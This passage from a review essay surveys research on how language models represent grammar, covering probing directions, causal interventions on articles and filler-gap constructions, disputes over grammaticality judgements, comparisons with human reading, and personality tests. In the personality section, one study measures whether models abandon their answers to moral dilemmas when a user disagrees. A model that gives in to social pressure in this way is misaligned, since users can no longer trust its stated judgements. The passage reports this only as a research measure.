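which has no component along φ. To check that the method removes what it should, Li and Kim also subtracted the average of 26 directions from other grammar datasets. The probes then fell to chance. This is also good evidence that different kinds of grammatical error have a direction in common.

A direction computed from one BLiMP dataset usually worked on others. Leaving out pairs of datasets about the same phenomenon lowered the success rate at the end of the sentence by only 2.2 points. But accuracy was 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, and 14 points higher at the word where the error appears. Some of what the probe detects is therefore specific to one type of error.

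Transfer between languages depended heavily on the model. In the five models with the strongest signal, Li and Kim computed θ from English and tested it on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin. In the two Llama models, θ did nearly as well as a direction computed from the tested language. In OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, the success rate fell sharply, although both had a detectable signal within the other languages. Some grammatical contrasts also went undetected across models, even in English. Li and Kim don't know whether the models fail to represent these contrasts or represent them in a way that the probe misses.

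### Why a readable property may go unused

None of this shows that a model uses θ when it chooses a word. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives a reason for doubt, though it studies how models handle conflicting instructions. Of the directions it compares in one Llama model, the difference between class averages separated the cases best. But adding this direction to the model's states scored only 0.156 on the study's measure of the desired behaviour, while adding a direction that separated the cases less well scored 0.530.

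Grammar probes can mislead in a similar way. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained probes to recover which word depends on which in a sentence. Across 32 models, the probes' accuracy did not predict the models' scores on BLiMP. For some hard items, they also checked whether the probe found the link that mattered, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model chose the right sentence. The two results agreed in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases.

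The one clear exception was reflexive agreement, where better probe performance correlated with better scores. But the performance of a control probe trained on similarity of word meaning, which has nothing to do with sentence structure, correlated with scores on irregular word forms. An isolated correlation is therefore weak evidence. The models may still use sentence structure that these probes measure badly, so the result is stronger evidence against the probes than against the models.

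Interventions need controls as well. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) describes pushing models' states along directions meant to represent what makes general statements acceptable, such as whether they are true. The models answered on a rating scale. Just before the answer, a direction partly encodes the number the model is about to give, so pushing along it raises the rating whatever factor the direction is meant to represent. To control for this, the study also used states from before the answer format appears and compared the results with those from pushing along a random direction.

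### A wug test by intervention

English speakers say "a university" but "an hour" because the article depends on the first sound of the next word, not its first letter. A language model receives tokens rather than sounds or letters. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) asked how three models with one to three billion parameters choose between "a" and "an".

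Kim and Lee started with a probe on the embeddings, the lists of numbers with which tokens enter the model. They labelled each token "a" or "an", according to which article came before it at least 95 per cent of the time in Wikipedia. The training set contained 9,000 to 10,000 tokens whose spelling agrees with the label, such as "banana" and "apple". The test set contained only exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", on which a classifier relying on spelling would always be wrong. The probes got 41 out of 41, 39 out of 41 and 49 out of 50 right. When Kim and Lee removed the probe's direction, *d*, from the embeddings, a new classifier could not find the distinction, so the information lay along a single direction.

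To find out whether the models use this direction, they made up tokens. They drew 500 random embeddings with the same average and spread as real ones, removed whatever lay along *d*, and added back a chosen amount α:

z(α) = z̃ + αd

Here z̃ is the random embedding without its component along *d*. Each made-up token had 30 versions that differed only in α. The model had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ____", with the made-up token in the blank, and was given "I saw" as the start of its translation. The Chinese doesn't reveal which English article is right.

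The models chose "a" for almost every token when α had the value typical of words that take "a". They chose "an" for most tokens when α had the value typical of words that take "an". The preference for "a" was stronger, perhaps because "a" is much more common in English.

The word was new to the models, as it was to the child in Berko's test. Unlike Berko, Kim and Lee set the relevant feature directly in the embedding and held everything else about the token constant. Written invented words often resemble real ones and split into familiar pieces, whereas a made-up token is a single new unit and was much less similar to its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary than a real token is. Neither memorised pairs of articles and nouns nor resemblance to one particular known word can explain the result.

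But Berko's children had to work out from the sound of "wug" which ending it takes, whereas the made-up token's embedding already contained the equivalent information. The experiment shows that the models apply one general procedure to anything with the feature, but it does not show how real words get it. A model could have learned separately for each token that it follows "an", much as a learner of French memorises the gender of each noun and then applies a general rule of agreement.

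It is also doubtful that the feature represents a sound. Kim and Lee took their labels from the articles in the corpus, so *d* may just mean "goes with *an*". When they asked the models whether a made-up noun begins with a vowel sound, the answers hardly changed with α. They interpret this to mean that the models use separate knowledge for writing and for answering questions about sound. The simpler interpretation is that the direction never represented sound. Kim and Lee don't claim that the models apply a symbolic rule, and they use "rule-like" only to describe the models' behaviour.

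The model must choose the article before it has written the noun, so it needs some prediction of the noun. Kim and Lee trained another probe to predict the noun from the state just before the article. In the last layers, the right noun was among the probe's top five predictions about 90 per cent of the time. They then translated *d* into the terms of this earlier state and shifted the state along it. At the best layer, this switched the article in 84 to 90 per cent of cases, and in 86 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Similar interventions worked in French and Italian, though less often (75 and 66 per cent).

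### Do different constructions share a mechanism?

Many rules of syntax connect words that are far apart, which makes them a harder test than articles, which depend on the neighbouring word. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. In "I know that the man liked", an object such as "him" still has to follow. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. Questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked" all have fillers and gaps, and many theories assign them the same underlying structure.

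Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested this on seven constructions in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They ran a model on a sentence with a filler (state *s*) and on a matching one without (state *b*), then transplanted part of the first state into the second:

b′ = b + [(s − b)·a] a

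The transplant changes only the component of *b* along the direction *a*. Training adjusted *a* so that, after the transplant, the model would expect the sentence without a filler to stop, as if the sentence had one.

A search for a direction with the desired effect may find one that the model doesn't ordinarily use. The main test was therefore whether *a*, learned on some constructions, would also work on one left out of its training. It did, and in single-clause sentences the effect at every position was significantly larger than in two controls. One control was subject-verb agreement, which also connects distant words but involves no gap. The other contrasted verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, so the two possible continuations were the same but the choice between them depended on the verb.

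The transfer was weaker when one sentence was about a person ("who") and the other about a thing ("what"), even when both used the same construction, although the grammar of gaps is the same for both. Directions learned on single clauses lost most of their effect around the start of an embedded clause and recovered towards its verb. Directions learned on other constructions had the least effect on embedded questions and ordinary relative clauses. Both are common, and Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models develop separate mechanisms for frequent constructions, then reuse them for rarer ones.

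*Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) repeated the experiment on a small model trained on 100 million words, using questions and the much rarer pattern "The author, the teacher liked". On a scale where 0 means no effect and values above 8 count as strong, directions scored 10.6 and 9.8 when tested on the construction they came from. Directions from the rare pattern scored 7.8 on questions, while directions from questions scored 6.2 on the rare pattern. If the model borrowed from frequent constructions to handle rare ones, the second score should have been higher than the first. However, the difference disappeared with further training.

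Desai and Nair conclude that the model learns representations specific to items and constructions instead of a single general one. Their results seem to fit a mixture of specific and general representations better, since well over half of the effect carried over. They also found only weak effects after 10 million words, about what children hear between the ages of two and five. But children respond to such dependencies at around 18 months.

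The evidence on agreement comes from disabling parts of the model. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for the units (individual numbers in a model's states) that differ most between the two sentences in BLiMP's pairs. Setting the top 1 per cent to zero lowered accuracy on new pairs of the same type by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model.

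The three kinds of agreement (subject with verb, determiner with noun, reflexive with its antecedent) shared 15 to 23 per cent of these units, compared with 6 to 8 per cent between agreement and other phenomena. Datasets about quantifiers shared hardly any, even with each other. So agreement looks like a partly unified ability in these models, while the linguists' category of quantifiers may not correspond to any single ability in them.

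### One rule or many overlapping heuristics

A direction can pass a causal test and still be a summary of surface patterns. Suppose a model has three detectors for plural subjects, which respond to the nearest noun, the first noun, and familiar noun-verb pairs. If all three add their results to the same direction, a probe can read "plural" from it, and changing it will change the verb. The direction then combines these clues but contains no rule about subjects.

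*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes such a mechanism in language models doing arithmetic. Neurons respond to a range of numbers or to a pattern in the digits, and each makes certain answers more likely. Suppose a model is adding 37 and 25. If one neuron makes answers between 55 and 70 more likely and another does the same for answers ending in 2, together they make 62 the most likely answer without any procedure for addition.

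Grammaticality could work like this too. Li and Kim showed that θ doesn't track the probability of the whole sentence. But a direction that recorded an unexpected sequence of word types, such as a plural noun followed by a singular verb, would pass both that control and the plausibility control. It would also transfer between many kinds of error.

Finding the direction is therefore only half of the work. The researcher also has to find out what determines a sentence's position along it, and here a rule and a collection of heuristics lead to different expectations:

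| Experiment | One rule | Overlapping heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Make the clues conflict, then read the direction | It follows the subject | It follows the strongest clue or ends up in between |
| Disable a few of the units involved | Errors in all sentences that need the rule | Errors mainly in one kind of sentence |
| Transplant a state into another construction | Works about equally well everywhere | Works better the more similar the sentences are |
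| Change an irrelevant property, such as person or thing | No difference | Some difference |

On the last two rows, the filler-gap results lean towards heuristics, because transfer depended on similarity and on the difference between "who" and "what". However, separate heuristics for each construction would not explain why directions worked on constructions they were not trained on. The models may have a general mechanism that processes its input imperfectly, or heuristics that overlap so much that they act like one. Disabling units could help distinguish these possibilities if researchers checked which sentences the models then get wrong, not just how many.

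Boguraev and colleagues ask how systematic a behaviour has to be before it counts as following a rule. They point out that nearly all theories of syntax allow exceptions, and that people's use of language varies and contains errors. Uneven transfer between constructions might therefore be a flaw in the model's grammar or a property it shares with human grammar.

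## Knowledge, performance and comparison with people

The distinction between competence (what someone knows) and performance (what they do on a particular occasion) comes from linguistics. A tired person may make an agreement error but still know the rule. Every test score reflects performance, so an experimenter studying competence has to work out how the task itself affected the score.

A difficult task can hide knowledge. Hu and colleagues, in their paper on string probability, imagine a model that never saw the word "grammatical" in training. It could have learned English syntax as well as any other model and still be unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical. A lenient task can make knowledge appear where there is none. A model that answers "yes" to every question gets full marks on a test made up only of grammatical sentences.

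Not everyone thinks the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. Katzir argued in 2023 that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because the model always computes its probabilities the same way and more time would not help it. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, suggest treating the probabilities a model gives to sentences as its competence, and its answers to questions as its performance. They also note that models often correct an error when the prompt includes worked examples or when they can write out their reasoning first. This counts against Katzir's claim that more time would not help, at least for models that can use worked examples or written reasoning.

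### Asking whether a sentence is grammatical

The dispute over this distinction began when Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested three OpenAI models on 80 sentences, half of them grammatical. The sentences covered eight phenomena, such as negative polarity items and the order of adverbs. They asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times per sentence, which gave 2,400 answers.

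The table shows the results in per cent. The last two columns follow from the first two, because half of the sentences were grammatical.

| | Answered "yes" | Correct overall | Correct on grammatical sentences | Correct on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 69 | 49 |
| text-davinci-003 | 89.1 | 55.6 | 95 | 17 |
| ChatGPT (February 2023) | 75.0 | 57.0 | 82 | 32 |

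Text-davinci-003 said "yes" to 83 per cent of the ungrammatical sentences, so its high accuracy on the grammatical ones is weak evidence that it can tell the two apart. Eighty native speakers who judged the same sentences were far more accurate than the models on the ungrammatical ones.

The models also switched answers about a fifth of the time from one presentation of a sentence to the next. Dentella and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had no strategy at all, but random sampling could also explain it. With default settings, a model's answer is drawn at random from its probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 0.88, two answers in a row will differ in 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 21 per cent of cases, even though the probabilities never change.

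The conclusion that the models had not learned the relevant rules of grammar requires the further assumption that a model with those rules could report what they imply.

### Reading the probabilities instead

Hu and Levy tested that assumption on six models, three from OpenAI and three from Google's Flan-T5 family. They measured the same abilities directly, using the models' probabilities, and by asking the models questions worded in three ways. For a pair such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", one kind of question was whether a single sentence is good English, and another was which of the two is better.

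Two of the four experiments used 735 minimal pairs, 390 of them from BLiMP. One used questions about single sentences and the other used comparisons. A third experiment used pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", and in the fourth, models had to give the next word of a sentence. Measuring the model's probabilities directly nearly always worked best. Every model that could do the task at all did better on questions that showed both sentences than on questions about one. The less a question resembled ordinary word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the model's own probabilities.

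In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) reused Dentella's 80 sentences. They paired each with a sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature under test and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. The two davinci models scored at or near 100 per cent on every phenomenon except sentences with one clause nested inside another, where people were only 47.1 per cent correct. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, as measured by the models' probabilities, the more people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

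Some of the "wrong" human answers were probably not errors. For example, 43 per cent of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and her colleagues had labelled ungrammatical. Others accepted "themselves" to refer to one person, as many English speakers do.

Hu and colleagues also noticed that people had pressed one of two keys, while the models had answered freely. When they gave the models the instructions that people had seen, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all models but text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then matched the original labels more often than people did, but both davinci models stayed near chance. Text-davinci-003 had lost its bias, so the bias was not the reason for its low accuracy. It answered poorly in both formats, although its probabilities separated nearly all the pairs.

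### The rejoinder

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that the new test differed from the original because people had judged single sentences while the models compared two, and because more than half of the sentences were new. A single probability cut-off for all sentences classified only 58 to 60 per cent of them correctly, but even a model with perfect grammar would do badly by that standard, as an earlier section explained.

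Their second objection, that Hu and colleagues had no human choices between the paired sentences, is harder to answer. Calling the models' performance human-like requires results from people doing the same task. The correlation with human acceptance is some evidence of likeness, but it doesn't show whether the models are as accurate as people. The third objection is about scoring. One model, asked to reply "C" for correct or "N" for not correct, wrote "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which Hu and colleagues counted as a correct answer. No person would reply like that. But Leivada and colleagues don't say how many such replies there were, so it is unclear whether they affected the result.

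The probability results show that bad answers don't imply a lack of grammatical knowledge, contrary to the main conclusion of the 2023 study. They don't establish that the knowledge consists of rules, because a model could score well on these pairs by using the same shortcuts as on any others.

### How newer models answer

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025) repeated the experiment in September 2023 with the four phenomena that had caused the most trouble. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, they report that ChatGPT-4 was right 80 per cent of the time and people 76 per cent. The model did better than people only on grammatical sentences, where it scored 93.5 per cent. It also switched its answer slightly more often than people did (12.5 against 9.6 per cent).

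ChatGPT-4's bias towards "yes" had become much weaker but had not disappeared. The study describes the model as free of the bias because it was above chance on ungrammatical sentences too. But it answered correctly on 80 per cent of sentences overall and 93.5 per cent of the grammatical half, so it was right on about 66.5 per cent of the ungrammatical half and said "yes" roughly 63 per cent of the time. Dentella and colleagues also acknowledge that the test sentences had been online before ChatGPT-4 was tested on them.

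Asking models to rate sentences also works, at least for some constructions. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (Johnsen, 2025), ratings from GPT-4, Llama 3 and other models reliably separated good from bad versions of two constructions often used as evidence for hierarchical grammar. Models score highest when asked to compare sentences. In Tang and Qu's study of BLiMP, the three commercial models, which were asked to choose a sentence, agreed with the human majority far more often than the ten open models, which were judged by the probabilities they assigned.

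Those were different models, so the gap can't be attributed to the method. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) compared the methods on the same 17 open models, which had 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. The test used stress, marked with capitals, bold or italics. If Mary gave her teacher only a book and gave another book to a friend, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. The 282 pairs covered this context and five others in which the right stress depends on what came before.

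Every model scored above chance when judged by the probabilities it gave the two sentences. Small models did worse when asked directly, as in the earlier studies. But the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when asked to choose between the two sentences than when judged by probability, and the best reached 95.3 per cent. Asking about a single sentence remained a weak method.

Pasternak's explanation is that these models rarely produce unprompted bold type or capitals, so the probabilities of such sentences are low for reasons unrelated to meaning. If so, stranger markings should hurt performance measured by probabilities more than performance measured by choices. When Pasternak replaced the usual formatting with random strings of punctuation around the stressed word, the number of cases in which choosing reliably beat probability rose from five to twelve.

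Probabilities can therefore also fail to show what a model knows. Pasternak compares them to a test of production and prompting to a test of comprehension, since a prompted model reads the sentence instead of producing it. That can't be the whole difference, because the model also reads the sentence in yes-or-no questions, which gave the worst results. Showing the model both sentences probably helps by making clear what the question is about.

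A good answer may also come from a different kind of knowledge. In 2025, Siyuan Song and two colleagues looked for signs that models use their own probabilities when they judge grammar, and found none. A model might instead have learned facts about English, as a person learns the rules of chess from a book. GPT-5.4 sorts "asneld" with "asleep" but still prefers "the asneld cat", which is consistent with this explanation.

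### Which differences in treatment matter

People in an experiment usually get instructions, often some practice, and a check that they are paying attention. As *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* notes, Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that people and machines can seem to differ in ability when they differ only in how they were tested. Andrew Lampinen made a similar case in 2023 with a study of nested sentences. The dispute over Dentella's sentences allows a closer look at which differences in testing affected the outcome.

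| | People | Models | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | One of two keys | Free text | Large: with matched instructions, the "yes" bias disappeared in all but one model |
| What the score is based on | A judgement of one sentence | In the reanalysis, a comparison of two | Large: the davinci models went from near chance to near 100 per cent on most phenomena |
| Exclusion | 14 of 94 people removed for failing attention checks | No check | Probably small |
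| Order of sentences | 100 trials on a single phenomenon | All eight phenomena mixed | Unknown |

In the first row, some of the models differ as well as the instructions, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were not in the original study. The comparison is most direct for text-davinci-003, which was in both studies.

Excluding people probably mattered little to the comparison with the original models. If the excluded people, about one in seven, had all been guessing, including them would lower a human average of 76 per cent to about 72, still far above the models' 57 per cent. Exclusion matters more when the scores are close, as with ChatGPT-4, whose four-point lead over people would double.

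The order of the sentences could matter more than it seems to. Each participant saw the same ten sentences, five with a particular flaw and five without, ten times, plus the attention checks. This gave people practice, even without feedback, because they had a chance to work out what the flaw was. Their accuracy rose over the repetitions. The models got the sentences for all phenomena in one random sequence. A fairer test would either give the models a block of sentences on one phenomenon or mix the phenomena for people too.

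### Ten human patterns out of twelve

When models and people get comparable tasks, their answers often agree. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2024) ran 12 psycholinguistic experiments on ChatGPT and on Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They preregistered their predictions and analyses and presented every item 1,000 times. ChatGPT showed the human pattern in ten experiments and Vicuna in seven. The table gives results from five of the experiments. If a model behaves like people, the first percentage in each pair should be higher.

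| What people tend to do | ChatGPT | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Match invented words like "maluma", rather than "takete", with round shapes | 79 / 49 | 38 / 32 |
| Use "she" for invented names ending in a vowel ("Pelcra"), rather than a consonant ("Pelcrad") | 71 / 25 | 40 / 2 |
| Write "showed his hand to the nurse" after using the same structure, rather than after "showed the nurse his hand" | 71 / 58 | 81 / 51 |
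| Notice the mistake when a question calls Snoopy a mouse, rather than a cat | 17 / 13 | 1.7 / 2.2 (not human-like) |
| Choose "math" over "mathematics" when the context makes the word predictable, rather than when it doesn't | 26 / 20 (not human-like) | 31 / 31 (not human-like) |

The preceding story made no reliable difference to how either model interpreted ambiguous sentences like "The hunter killed the poacher with the rifle". People are more likely to take the rifle as the poacher's if the story has mentioned two poachers, because the rifle then identifies one of them.

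The totals of ten and seven count effects that were statistically reliable and in the right direction, whatever their size. ChatGPT's four-point difference on Snoopy counts as human-like, but its six-point difference on "math" does not, because the "math" difference varied too much between items. Cai and colleagues therefore have good evidence that many human tendencies also occur in models, but the totals are a poor measure of how closely models match people.

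The results don't show how the models acquired these tendencies. Reusing a structure is a form of syntactic priming, and Kodner and Gupta found a priming effect in an n-gram model, which has no representation of syntax. The link between "maluma" and round shapes is even more striking because these models received only text, with no sounds or images. They may have learned it from the spelling of real words or from the many written accounts of this experiment.

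Judgements about categories raise the same difficulty. People accept "Lions have manes" but reject "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. Psychologists attribute this to how people represent categories. A model that gives the same two verdicts may represent lions in the same way, or the first sentence may just be far more common in its training data. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* warns against inferring a shared process from such agreement. To support that inference, a researcher would have to vary the factors that affect people's judgements and show that they affect the model's too.

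### Better at predicting words, worse at predicting readers

Models can also differ from people by doing a task too well. Until about 2022, the better a model predicted the next word, the better its surprisal matched human reading times, but then the relationship reversed. Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to models' memory for both the training text and the text being read.

Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion words, at least 150,000 times as many as an English-speaking child encounters by age 12. Models also retain text much better than people do, sometimes after only a few exposures. A fact that many readers don't know, such as Elvis Presley's birthplace, can therefore be highly predictable to a model. Accordingly, large models underestimate how much proper names slow readers down, and the largest models do so most. In another study, a little further training on biology and physics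 textbooks improved models' match with readers who knew the subject, but too much made it worse.

The other difference is that a transformer keeps an exact record of the preceding text within its context window. If a passage occurs twice, a model can assign probabilities close to 1 to the words of the second occurrence. People read the passage faster the second time, but not nearly as much faster as they would if they remembered every word.

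This could explain why models have so little trouble with some sentences that people find hard:

- In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers struggle to work out who ate the malt. Reading slows at "ate", but models' surprisal doesn't predict this.
- People often accept a verb that agrees with the wrong noun. Transformers make this error much less often.
- In "The old man the boat", most readers take "man" for a noun and have to start again when they find no verb. Such garden-path sentences cause severe difficulty in people, but models' surprisal predicts only a mild one.

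Several studies have weakened models' access to earlier words, and the models then usually matched human reading times better, though Oh and Linzen also cite a contrary result. They call the evidence for their account preliminary because most of the reading data come from newspapers and stories that were not written to test memory. They propose measuring how fast people read sentences about particular facts, then asking those people whether they knew the facts.

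Another possibility for garden-path sentences is that surprisal theory is incomplete. If rebuilding the structure of a sentence takes effort beyond that of reading an unexpected word, even a model with the same expectations as a reader would underestimate the delay. Changing the model's memory would then be the wrong fix. Researchers could check by asking people to continue "The old man". If the expectations shown by their continuations also predict too small a delay, the problem is in the theory rather than the model.

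None of these mismatches shows that a model lacks knowledge. A model that keeps track of all three animals follows the sentence better than most readers do. Some of Dentella's nested sentences lacked a verb, and people missed this so often that they scored below chance. A model that noticed every missing verb would also be less like people because it was more accurate.

### When a personality score stops predicting behaviour

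Some human tests have no correct answers, so they are useful only if their scores predict something. People who score high on a self-control questionnaire, for example, tend to behave differently from people who score low. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' scores also predict their behaviour in *The Personality Illusion*.

In one study, researchers gave 12 instruction-tuned models two questionnaires, one about the five main personality traits and one about self-regulation. The models also did tasks adapted from psychology. One task measured risk-taking by how many of 32 cards a model would turn over, when good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. Another measured whether a model gave up its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. People with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks, and more agreeable people tend to give in to others more.

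The models described themselves quite consistently, but only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82 per cent of its links in the human direction. GPT-4o reached 68 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 per cent, neither clearly above chance.

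This analysis differs from the human research because psychologists compare different people, whereas Han and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same model under slightly different settings. A person who filled in the questionnaire 27 times would also vary only slightly, and those variations might predict little. The results therefore don't show whether a more agreeable model gives in more often than a less agreeable one.

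Their second experiment avoided this problem by deliberately producing large differences. When the prompt told the models to be agreeable, their agreeableness scores rose steeply, but they gave in to users hardly more often than before. Instructions to show self-control raised self-regulation scores without reliably changing how many cards the models turned over. A psychologist who found a similar gap between a person's self-description and behaviour would discard the questionnaire.

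Differences in personality scores between models are therefore hard to interpret. Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *R.U.Psycho?*, found that larger models in one Qwen family scored higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness. The larger models may be more agreeable and conscientious, or they may be better at recognising which reply earns which score, as the contamination tests found many models can. Researchers would have to observe how the models behave to find out.
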